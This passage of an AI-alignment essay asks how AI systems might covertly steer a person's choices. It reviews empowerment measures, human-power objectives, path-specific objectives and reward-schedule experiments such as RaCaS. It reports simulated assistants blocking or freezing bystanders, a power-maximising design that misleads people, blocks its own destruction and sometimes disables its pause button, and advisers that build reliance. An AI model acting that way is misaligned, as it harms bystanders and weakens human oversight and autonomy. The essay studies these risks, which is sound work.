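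Pettit thinks such constraints require power to be divided among authorities that check one another. Dividing power would also weaken steering directly. If two rivals split the hundred small pushes equally and pushed in opposite directions, Ruth's chance of ending up in hospital management would fall from 97 percent back to 46 percent. But if they wanted the same thing or made a deal, it would return to 97 percent.

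A body strong enough to check the architect might also dominate Ruth. Kolodny raises this objection about citizens who control their state, drawing on work by Thomas Simpson. Pettit replies that a group may be able to carry out a few ready-made plans without being able to do whatever it likes. Drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists. An overseer that could only halt the architect or publish its records would likewise have little power over Ruth. But it would also be unable to counter methods its designers hadn't foreseen.

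Pettit offers a "tough-luck test" for contestable rules. People who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think that a fair system would have produced it even if the authorities bore them no ill will. Ruth's career fails a version of this test, because the letters she got depended on somebody's plan for her. But the test requires working out what would have happened without the plan, and perhaps only the architect can do that.

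Commitments that others can verify would reduce this dependence on the architect's word. Sparrow considers building an AI that could never want to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent might also make permanent a mistaken idea of those interests.

A narrower commitment would be easier to check. If the architect had to choose Ruth's three employers from the twenty by a public draw, anyone could confirm that the draw was fair without understanding the architect's reasoning. If the hospital were her second choice of the twenty, a draw would make it her favourite among the three only 13 percent of the time, whereas an architect who picked the letters could make sure of it. Ruth would lose the benefit of a list chosen well for her. The draw would also cover only the letters, so the architect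 would still control the bus timetable, the lease and the seating plan.

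## The proposal to protect what a person is able to bring about

Some AI researchers want to protect what a person is able to bring about, as well as the boundary around the person. If Ruth could become a teacher, a brewer or a hospital manager, anyone who closes two of those careers to her has taken something away, even without touching her. A rule that protects what people can bring about might restrain the choice architect where boundary rules fail, because it applies to a person's surroundings.

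The best-known measure of what a person is able to bring about is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes the measure as combining how much someone can influence their environment with how much of that influence they can perceive.

### Four open doors

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states of the world:

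Emp(s) = maxₚ I(A ; S′ | s)

Here, s is the present situation, A is the person's action, S′ is the situation some time later, and p is a way of acting, which gives each available action a probability. I is mutual information, as in Critch's formula for infiltration. "Channel capacity" is Shannon's term for the most information a line can carry.

Suppose Ruth has to leave a hall by one of four open doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks a door at random, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and her choice settles all of it. No other way of choosing gives a higher number, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone locks three of the doors, she ends up in the same room whatever she does, and her empowerment is 0.

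Suppose someone unlocks the doors again but makes one so pleasant, with music and the smell of coffee, that Ruth always takes it. Her empowerment is back to 2 bits, because the maximum covers every way she could act and nothing prevents her from picking a door at random. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the maximising way of acting "a device for scoring the state" and doesn't treat it as a prediction of what the person will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes empowerment as a measure of possibility.

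Empowerment therefore falls when an architect narrows Ruth's options, but not when the architect steers her among open ones. If the college really offers all five evening courses, Ruth has 2.3 bits of empowerment over which one she takes, compared with 1 bit if it offers only bookkeeping and welding. This makes empowerment an improvement on infiltration, which is zero even for a curated menu.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the maximum is needed with the example of a person who has a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine have the same effect and one has a different effect. Acting at random would transmit less than a tenth of a bit, although the person can choose between two outcomes. Taking the maximum gives one full bit.

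### Scoring what the person actually does

A measure could use Ruth's real behaviour instead of taking the maximum. It would then measure the information that actually passes from her actions to later states, which *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls "effective empowerment". This is 0 bits when she always takes the pleasant door, and would be 0.24 bits if she took each of the other doors 1 percent of the time.

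This catches the steering, but it also raises false alarms. If Ruth loves reading and always takes the door to the library, her effective empowerment is also 0, although nobody has arranged anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that generating this kind of information requires randomness, which pursuing a goal avoids. An assistant also rarely knows how a person will behave. Yang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the person acts at random, which brings the score for the pleasant door back to 2 bits.

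Measuring Ruth's influence over a whole day can help detect the architect. Suppose that whichever door she takes in the morning, the architect arranges the rest of her day so that she chooses to be in the library by evening. Her morning choice then has no effect on where she ends up, so a measure that varied only her first action, and let her decision rule determine the rest, would give 0 bits and detect the architect. The standard measure varies all of her actions during the day, so it also counts routes she could take only by acting out of character. But the narrower measure can't distinguish someone the architect has steered to the library from a keen reader who would have gone there anyway.

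### Helping one person at another's expense

Researchers have used empowerment as a goal for AI assistants, partly because the assistant then doesn't have to guess what a person wants. *AvE* (2020) tested this on simulated people trapped by blocks in a corner or in the middle of a grid. The assistant could help by moving the blocks, without knowing where the person was trying to go.

Yang and colleagues asked what happens when another person is present. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander are programs that take the shortest route to their goals. They earn their rewards independently and can share the goal square, so they have no reason to compete. The assistant knows neither goal and learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment.

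In the first layout, the assistant pushed a box away from the user and left it blocking a hallway that the bystander needed. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The bystander also lost empowerment in three other layouts, in which the assistant had different abilities:

- When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.
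- When it had no body and could move any box, it still cut off the bystander.
- When it could also freeze the bystander for four time steps, it learned to do so, and did it more often as training went on.

Freezing someone crosses their boundary, but moving a box into a hallway is much closer to what Ruth's architect does. Harming the bystander was not the assistant's goal in either case. Yang and colleagues got the same results when they replaced empowerment with three simpler measures, such as the number of different states the user could reach.

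They then moved the goals and keys around the first layout to make 110 versions. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. These figures come from a layout that the researchers designed with a bottleneck and with the user trapped at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint that found a measurable loss for the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of procedurally generated environments.

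Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment mostly solved the problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 versions and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. An assistant that served only Ruth's neighbour could narrow Ruth's options even if none of its goals concerned her.

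### Power that a person doesn't know about

Empowerment also counts options a person has never heard of. Ruth could write to any of the twenty employers who would hire her, so she has 4.3 bits of empowerment over where she works. Hearing from only three of them doesn't change her score, because the other seventeen would still hire her if she wrote to them. So the measure, taken literally, misses even the curated menu that got her into the hospital.

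The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* illustrates the problem with the example of a person who receives a remote control for the universe without learning what the buttons do. This person could bring about an enormous number of things but isn't "particularly empowered". They still meet the requirement that empowered people can perceive the results of their actions, because they would perceive what a button did after pressing it.

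Wrong information has a similar effect. If someone swaps the signs on Ruth's four doors, each door still leads to a different room and her empowerment is still 2 bits, but she enters the wrong room whenever she follows a sign. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar example for a related measure, the information that outcomes give about a person's goal. In their example, a person attains either of two goals 90 percent of the time. Swapping the outcomes leaves the information at 0.9 bits but reduces the success rate to zero.

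People seem to care about having an effect they can recognise. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects empowerment with the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none. It also cites experiments in which people found a control task frustrating when their empowerment was low. But Ruth wouldn't learn of the problem with her architect through such frustration. Her applications succeed and her plans work out, so she has good reason to feel in control.

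### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham's more ambitious proposal is to make human power the objective of an AI system. They set it out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) they derived most of the formulas from axioms. Their main objection to empowerment is that it doesn't measure whether people can attain their goals.

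Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which an assistant that maximised a person's empowerment would block all of the person's goals. The person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but provides a board of seven switches. On each move the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight options per move and 9 bits of empowerment over the three moves. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person attain any of the goals, which gives only 3.7 bits.

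For Heitzig and Potham, a goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. Their system never tries to find out which goals Ruth actually has. For each possible goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that she would attain g if she were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. The formula follows from several requirements, including that all goals count equally, that unreachable goals add nothing, and that power over unrelated parts of life adds up. It is also meant to give reliable options more weight. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses can bring about any of four outcomes with probability one half, which for ζ = 2 gives log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

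Counting all goals equally makes the result depend on how somebody lists them. If the list has fifty different hospital posts and one entry for teaching, Ruth loses only 0.03 bits if teaching is closed off. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can be manipulated, and suggest deriving it from the states in the system's model of the world. The result would then depend on how finely the model divides up hospitals and schools.

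The total for a population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. This goes further than adding up empowerment, as the joint assistant in Disempower-Grid did. If helping the user raised their power from 1 bit to 4 and cost the bystander their only bit, the plain sum would rise from 2 to 4, but P would fall slightly with ξ at 1. Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last choice between two options in this way. The protection has limits, however. With ξ at 1, giving two other people more than 2 bits each would justify taking Ruth's last bit. To rule this out for any gain to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

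The system then adds up power over time, with further penalties for uncertainty and for periods when people have little power. It favours actions with high scores but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, because the formula will almost certainly leave out some important aspects of power.

### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from simple models. The system makes binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will react. It asks for confirmation when people might give an order by mistake. If 10 percent of orders are mistakes and each step of delay brings a 1 percent loss, it asks once before obeying.

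The system usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently remove its help. It doesn't always keep the pause button working, however. In one simulation, a person had a baseline power of 100 bits with the system's help and 90 without it. The system kept the button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven.

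It also keeps menus short. In the model, people choose the option they want more often than any other option, but make more mistakes on longer lists. At one plausible error rate, Ruth would get the job she wanted 79 percent of the time from a list of three, 60 percent from a list of six and 28 percent from a list of twenty. Her power would be 0.89, 1.09 and 0.65 bits respectively, so the system would send her about six letters.

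The formula gives every job equal weight, so all lists of six score the same. An architect who cared where Ruth worked could choose which six jobs to list, making any of her top fifteen choices her favourite of the six, and still get the best possible score.

The objective is better at handling power that people don't know they have, because its estimates depend on a model of what people know and how they behave. A job Ruth has never heard of adds little to her score, so the system has a reason to tell her about it. But Heitzig and Potham expect that the system might also mislead people about one another's behaviour when the truth would make them less able to attain their goals. For instance, it could assure each of two wary neighbours that the other is certain to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe and what its own model predicts.

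They also worry about people depending on the system. One remedy is to have it plan as though it might break down or start minimising human power. This partly addresses the republican complaint about domination, since options that Ruth has only while the system remains friendly would count for less.

### The pleasant door again

Heitzig and Potham allow for bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited attention and make mistakes. In one version of their model, people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect deliberation. Whether this version detects the pleasant door depends on how the door influences Ruth.

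Suppose first that the pleasant door distracts her. Half the time she wanders through it out of habit, whatever she meant to do, and otherwise she goes where she intended. She can then be certain of getting through the pleasant door, but has only a 50 percent chance of getting through any other door she chooses. If only the doors count as goals and the discount for delay is left out, her power is log₂(1 + 3 × ¼), or 0.81 bits, compared with 2 bits in a hall without distractions. The system would therefore have a reason to remove the music and the coffee, and more generally to put people in situations where they think clearly.

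The comparison changes if Ruth is already absent-minded. If habit took her through a random door half the time, she would have a 62.5 percent chance of getting through whichever door she wanted, and her power would be 0.64 bits. If one door were made so pleasant that she always took it when absent-minded, her power would rise to 0.81 bits. The objective rewards steering in this case because its preference for reliability counts it as a gain when an easily attained goal becomes easier and a harder one becomes harder by the same amount.

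Now suppose that the door doesn't distract Ruth, and she takes it because she likes it best. If she wanted one of the other rooms, she would walk straight there. Every estimate is 1 and her power is 2 bits, as if the door were plain. The architect has affected which goal she pursues, but the formula measures only how well she would do at each goal if she pursued it. Modelling her mistakes better can't fix this, because she isn't making any. The same is true of the hospital job when the architect raises the salary and leaves teaching open.

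Very weak influence of this kind may be enough to narrow what people choose. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which people choose among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI system nudges the values with 1/200 of the force of the drift. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated people came to choose just one action, even though the AI system knew the people's values perfectly, had no hidden aims, and left all four actions available.

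A system whose only aim was human power would have no particular reason to do this to Ruth when she is thinking clearly, since it wouldn't improve her score. But Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a limit on systems that pursue other aims. Within that limit, a system that aimed to have Ruth in hospital management could make the hospital as pleasant as possible.

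## The proposal to restrict the aims of whoever shapes the surroundings

Limits on what an architect may do don't change the architect's goal, so some researchers want to restrict what a powerful AI system may aim at.

### Extending the boundary to the choice of aims

A forum post from September 2024, *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to hurt a man called Steve but won't pierce his boundary. Under this very strict boundary, the AI may do nothing that affects what Steve does or experiences, and it has no access to information inside him. It can still create minds that Steve would care about and hurt them without his ever finding out. Bob, an enemy of Steve's who knew him before the AI existed, can tell it which minds to create.

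Designers could add a rule against creating such minds. But an AI cleverer than the designers would think of another method, and they can't write rules against methods they can't imagine. The author compares this to keeping a powerful AI inside a human-built box. Even an AI that sincerely cares about the boundary can hurt Steve while respecting it.

The author concludes that protection has to start earlier, when the AI adopts its preferences about Steve. If that decision falls outside Steve's boundary, the boundary can't stop the AI from adopting a preference for hurting him. An "Extended Membrane" is a boundary that includes this decision. The author argues that without one, no formalism can reliably protect Steve from an AI that acts autonomously, takes its goals from billions of people and applies the same rules to all of them.

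This extension avoids much of the trouble with wide boundaries. If everyone's boundary covered everything they cared about, two people who loved the same monument could make contradictory demands about it. But Steve's say over preferences about Steve doesn't conflict with his neighbour's say over preferences about the neighbour. Some overlap remains, because a wish that the two of them marry is about both. The AI could adopt such wishes only when both people agree.

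The author calls the condition necessary but "definitely not sufficient". An AI with no wish to hurt Steve might still treat the monument in a way that makes him regret that the AI exists. To show that meeting a necessary condition can guarantee very little, the author invents Gregg, who thinks any AI must torture heretics and counts most people as heretics. Designers should reject any plan that pleases Gregg, but a plan to torture everybody would displease him too. The author proposes no formalism, so it remains unclear how a decision made during an AI's training could fall inside Steve's boundary.

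One reader wanted to avoid the situation by relying on AI tools under a democratic world government, with no autonomous AI. The author replied that a tool also needs a definition of "explanation" that excludes undue influence on its users. Such a definition might work for questions about one subject but fail for another.

### An architect with good intentions

Suppose instead that the AI wants Steve to live well, which it takes to mean being calm, fit and married, and it arranges his surroundings accordingly. The condition as worded rules this out, because the AI's preference is about Steve and he had no say in it.

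The author's only argument for the condition is the danger of harm. Someone who thinks this AI does Steve nothing but good might prefer a weaker condition that rules out only hostile preferences. But the reasoning about cleverness applies to any aim. To stop the AI from making Steve calm, fit and married, designers would again have to foresee every way of doing it. If arranging people's lives by a standard they never chose wrongs them, protecting them requires keeping the AI from adopting that standard in the first place. The argument doesn't show that arranging their lives this way does wrong them.

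Ruth's architect would need her agreement before sending any letters. At twenty-five she might have refused, or asked for help finding work she would enjoy, which is a much looser aim than hospital management.

However, the condition has a gap because it covers only preferences that refer to Ruth. An architect who wants the city to have a well-run hospital has no preference about her, but may work out that she would make a good manager and choose her three letters accordingly. The architect would then be using Ruth as a means to an aim that isn't about her.

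### Cutting one path

AI researchers have a formal way to detect when a system could use someone as a means. In a causal influence diagram, arrows show what affects what, and labels mark the system's decisions and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over something if, roughly, influencing that thing is a way to affect the system's utility. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the utility.

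Suppose an automated job service sends Ruth letters every month and gets a point whenever she applies for a job. Letters can earn points along two paths:

- letters → applications → points
- letters → tastes → applications → points

The first path exists because Ruth can apply only for jobs she has heard of. The second exists because reading about hospitals month after month makes her keener on them. This second path gives the service an incentive to control her tastes. Designers can remove that incentive by cutting the arrow from letters to tastes in the calculation that scores the service, though the real letters will still affect Ruth.

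Everitt and colleagues suggested this kind of cut for recommender systems, which might manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. The designers would reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method, the path-specific objective, which scores an action only by its effects along permitted paths. Whatever is off limits takes the value it would have had under some default action.

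Suppose the service can send Ruth either hospital letters or a mixed selection for two months, and earns one point per application. Mixed letters lead to an application half the time each month. Hospital letters lead to one 40 percent of the time in the first month, but reading them raises the figure to 90 percent in the second. The expected score is 1.3 points for hospital letters and 1 point for mixed letters, so an ordinary service sends the hospital letters. A path-specific objective with mixed letters as the default calculates the score as if Ruth's tastes were what they would have been after mixed letters. The expected score for hospital letters then falls to 0.8, so the service sends the mixed ones.

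Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to rank them. Ruth's tastes are delicate too, and with this method designers don't have to decide which tastes she ought to have.

In one test case, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for 10 points. An agent that isn't allowed to aim at moving the person goes the long way, for 1 point. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path too. Similarly, a job service built this way wouldn't make Ruth keen on hospitals to earn points, but if a television drama made her keen on them, the service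 would take full advantage.

The cut also doesn't stop the service from curating the menu. If the service got points only for hospital applications, it could leave out the teaching posts. This would work along the first path, without changing Ruth's tastes. Designers could put her applications off limits as well, but then no path would connect letters with points, and the service would have no incentive to write to her.

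### Intended and foreseen effects

Everitt and colleagues point out that instrumental control incentives leave out side effects. Even if a system's best course of action always changes someone's opinions, the system has no incentive to control those opinions unless the change affects its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links this to a formal account of intention, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. The doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy similarly distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones.

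An architect who foresees that Ruth will end up working in the hospital, but doesn't aim for it, won't change the letters to make sure it happens. If Ruth had been a different person, she might therefore have had a different career. So removing the aim ends steering in the strict sense, where somebody else has picked the result.

However, the influence may be just as strong. Suppose hospital letters had appealed to Ruth more from the start and led her to apply 60 percent of the time. Even if the calculation held her tastes fixed, hospital letters would score 1.2 and mixed letters would score 1. The service would send the hospital letters, and she would grow as fond of hospitals as she would if someone had planned it.

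Farquhar and colleagues found such an effect in a simulated recommender system whose users are designed to grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they show people the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if people's preferences are also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do damage, and this stability is hard to prove.

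Side effects can also consistently push a person in one direction, as deliberate nudges can. If hospital letters always get the most replies, all the small pushes Ruth receives may be toward the hospital, even if nobody wants her to end up there.

A service with no aims concerning her tastes has no reason to warn her or vary the letters, even if it foresees this, because protecting her tastes would also be an aim. Farquhar and colleagues accept this consequence and distinguish their method from designs that try to keep the delicate thing unchanged.

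### People whose preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader definition that includes foreseen effects. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every best way of pursuing it changes how those people's preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing. The paper examines eight possible objectives for systems whose users' preferences change, and finds that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

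Path-specific objectives resemble the "natural shifts" objective, which judges results by the preferences people would have had without the system. A system with this objective doesn't try to help people improve on those preferences, and it can still push them in directions they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. A system that judges results by the preferences he would have had without it will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it after he has come to loathe it.

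Their list also includes the benevolent architect's approach, which they call "privileged reward". The designer picks one correct standard and judges every outcome by it. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the standard leads to good behaviour, but they think such a standard is hard to find.

One of their own proposals lets a system act only if every version of the person that could come about would like the result at least as much as the system doing nothing. This would stop Ruth's architect if even one possible Ruth would have preferred the architect to do nothing, but it often stops helpful systems too.

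The forum post's author makes a similar complaint about davidad's proposal to limit negotiations over an AI's behavior to actions that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. If two people each insist that any AI must punish the other, no action qualifies. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, a single person's possible selves can disagree so much that no action qualifies for them either.

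### Systems with no stake in the result

Researchers are still developing causal diagrams of this kind. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses that include defining manipulation and designing recommender systems that don't polarise people's politics. In other recent work, researchers look for training methods and conditions of use that reduce a system's incentive to influence people.

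*MONA* (2025) applies Everitt and colleagues' path criterion to a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. A MONA system has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces, while an ordinary system has an incentive to control every later state. A MONA system wouldn't spend a year making Ruth keener on hospitals to earn rewards later. It might still make her keener one letter at a time if the overseer approved, so the overseer's aims for her matter more.

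Another approach is to build AI that only makes predictions, such as Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that the answers of such a system would still affect the world through the people who act on them. If the system were maximising its long-term accuracy, it could benefit from making the world more predictable, and Ruth is easier to predict if she always walks along the canal.

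To avoid this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a training process that depends only on a fixed set of data and the system's starting assumptions. Nothing that happens after the predictor answers a question counts as a reward. The predictor can forecast what Ruth will do when she reads a letter, or even when she reads the forecast, but training never favours a forecast because of its effects. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which nothing in the training encourages.

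The proof doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor for harmful purposes. Ruth's architect could ask the predictor which three letters would get her into the hospital. The design includes a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause specified harms, but someone would have to specify steering as a harm and distinguish it from ordinary help for the guardrail to block this one.

A system's incentives also depend on how long it deals with someone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only talk and whose reward is the user's approval. The more the user relies on the adviser, the more they approve of its answers. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

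In Oberman's worked example, an answer that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval immediately and gains it at most 0.01 in each later round. Each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before. If the adviser gives such an answer in the first of 15 rounds, the later gains total 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. With 16 rounds they total 0.102, so building reliance gives a net gain.

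Resetting the relationship every 15 rounds therefore removes the incentive to steer, but it doesn't undo steering that has already happened. Checking messages one at a time is no substitute, because Oberman proves that every message passes a check on whether it moves the person further than their current reliance allows, even while that reliance grows. At one letter a month, Ruth's architect would have 120 rounds with her over ten years.

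### Help that depends on knowing the person

All of these designs allow the job service to predict what Ruth will do. The letters can still depend on her present tastes, so the service can suggest work she would like, but its objective leaves out how the letters change her tastes later.

The safeguard also depends on predictions. To score the letters, designers must estimate how Ruth's tastes would have developed under the default, and Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't reveal path-specific effects over more than one step. They suggest using a simulation, or freezing the person's tastes at their starting point if those tastes would have changed little. Over ten years, Ruth's tastes would probably change a lot, so designers might need a simulation of her about as good as the one that would let an architect steer her.

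Some kinds of help involve changing people. A tutor with no incentive to affect what Ruth understands has no reason to teach her. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Designers could permit effects on Ruth's knowledge of bookkeeping and forbid effects on how much she likes it, but teaching her could still change how much she likes it, because people often come to like what they learn to do well.

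The extended boundary handles this case better, because Ruth chose the course, which supplied the tutor's aim. It is harder to apply when people change their minds. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Both aims concern Alice and came from her, so letting her decide the assistant's aims doesn't settle whether it should order the fast food.

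## Experiments in which only the rewards were controlled

Researchers have measured how far a choice architect much weaker than Ruth's can steer people who choose repeatedly between two options on a screen. The architect decides only when each option gives a reward, and doesn't remove options or lie about results. Infiltration is zero because the rewards reach people only through their senses.

### A hundred choices, fifty rewards

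In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set out the rules of the Choice Engineering Competition, in which researchers compete to influence people's choices using only rewards. Each participant makes 100 choices between two options and tries to collect as many rewards as possible. Before each choice, a reward schedule places a reward on one option, both or neither. Over the whole session, it must place exactly 25 on each. After each choice, participants learn whether the option they chose had a reward, but not whether the other one did. The organisers pick a target option beforehand, and the schedule that draws the most choices to it wins.

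The equal split makes this difficult. On Ruth's walks to work, the architect could make the canal pleasant and the park muddy every day. Under the competition's rules, each path would have to be pleasant on 25 days out of 100, and the architect could choose only which days.

About 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules obey the rules. A designer can use a psychological principle to choose among them. For example, first impressions tend to last, so it might help to put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. A designer with a mathematical model of how people learn can instead search for the schedule that works best on the model. Dan and Loewenstein call the first approach choice architecture and the second choice engineering, though both designers are choice architects in Thaler and Sunstein's sense.

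They tried both approaches on a simulated participant that used Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The first-impressions schedule, a rule of thumb, drew 55 percent of the participant's choices to the target. A schedule optimised for Q-learning drew 64 percent, and one that also adapted to the participant's choices drew 70 percent. Schedules optimised for a different model of learning did worse than the rule of thumb, drawing 53 percent, or 52 percent if they adapted.

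The competition had one track for fixed schedules and one for adaptive schedules. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person was given one schedule, and the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well.

### The carrot and the stick

An adaptive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", had the best result in either track. Haran Shani-Narkiss, one of its designers, writes in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from testing fixed schedules on colleagues. They kept making remarks like "I think I've figured out the logic", and seemed to enjoy figuring it out as much as the rewards.

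*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a program that at first rewards every second click on the target. From the twelfth trial it rewards every third click, then every fourth and, in the middle of the session, every fifth, before the gaps shorten again. Someone who stays with the target can work out each pattern and then see it confirmed. If they try the other option, the pattern stops until they go back to the target. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program returns to an easier pattern, in case they are losing interest.

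RaCaS still has to place 25 rewards on the other option, and it puts many of them on trials when the target is also about to give a reward. A participant who has just clicked the target three times without a reward, and expects one on the fourth click, is very unlikely to switch at that moment. They collect the target's reward and never learn that the other option would have given one too. RaCaS places the remaining rewards on the final trials, when many participants have stopped exploring. In Ruth's case, the park would be at its best on mornings when she was confident of a good walk along the canal.

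The designers entered two slightly different versions, with 262 participants in total. Participants chose the target 70.4 percent of the time in one version and 69.2 percent in the other, or 69.8 percent overall. The standardised effect is 1.16, far above the averages reported in reviews of ordinary nudges. It also implies that participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If their results followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have chosen the target half the time or less.

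Following the pattern earned participants no extra rewards. Someone who clicked only on the target would collect exactly 25 rewards, and someone who chose by tossing a coin would average 25 too. The RaCaS participants averaged about the same. Those who divided their choices most evenly, with 40 to 60 percent on the target, averaged 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Exploring may not have caused the higher earnings, since finding a few rewards on the other side might have encouraged people to keep trying it. Participants facing the other entries generally earned more than those facing RaCaS, which suggests that RaCaS was unusually good at placing rewards where participants wouldn't find them.

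Everything the participants learned was true, but it was a misleading sample. On average, about three quarters of the rewards a person found came from the target, although it held only half of those available. A click on the other option even seemed less likely to be rewarded. Ruth's reasons for choosing the hospital were one-sided in the same way.

The target appeared to give more reward, so even someone with no interest in patterns would have favoured it. This also complicates the explanation that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues prefer, that people value regularity for its own sake. The designers concede that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control, the direct effect of correct predictions, or a dislike of uncertainty, though the difference may not matter to an architect who only wants the clicks. They suggest testing programs whose rewards differ in regularity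 and asking participants how much control they felt.

### Principles, models and the two tracks

RaCaS was based on an intuition about people, without a mathematical model of learning. Yet the competition's organisers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) found that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in their task. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) identifies the winning model as CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration). CATIE combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice, whereas Q-learning relies on estimates of the reward from each option.

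The two results are consistent if the organisers' conclusion is about fixed schedules, which are the same for everyone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of the competition's fixed track, and their own winning entry was in the adaptive track, where schedules respond to each person. On that reading, the best fixed schedule came from a model and the best adaptive one from a psychological principle.

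Even in the fixed track, the model's lead was small. RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points, so that schedule drew about 65 percent. The RaCaS team had also entered fixed schedules, based on intuitions about first impressions and people's reluctance to switch just after a reward. The better of these drew about 64 percent, and Shani-Narkiss says the difference from the winner was not statistically significant. Hebrew University reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition alone, but that may be true of most of them and not of the RaCaS team's better one.

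Researchers are still improving the models. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), a study on Google DeepMind's website, questions the common assumption that a few gradually updated quantities can summarise someone's past rewards and drive their next choice. Adaptive schedules based on better models might well outperform RaCaS.

### An adversary trained on other people's clicks

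An earlier experiment had already used a far more flexible model on nearly the same task. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an adaptive schedule without giving it any psychological principles. They did it in three steps:

1. **Learning how people choose.** They trained a neural network on the recorded choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. Given someone's past choices and rewards, the network predicted what they would do next.
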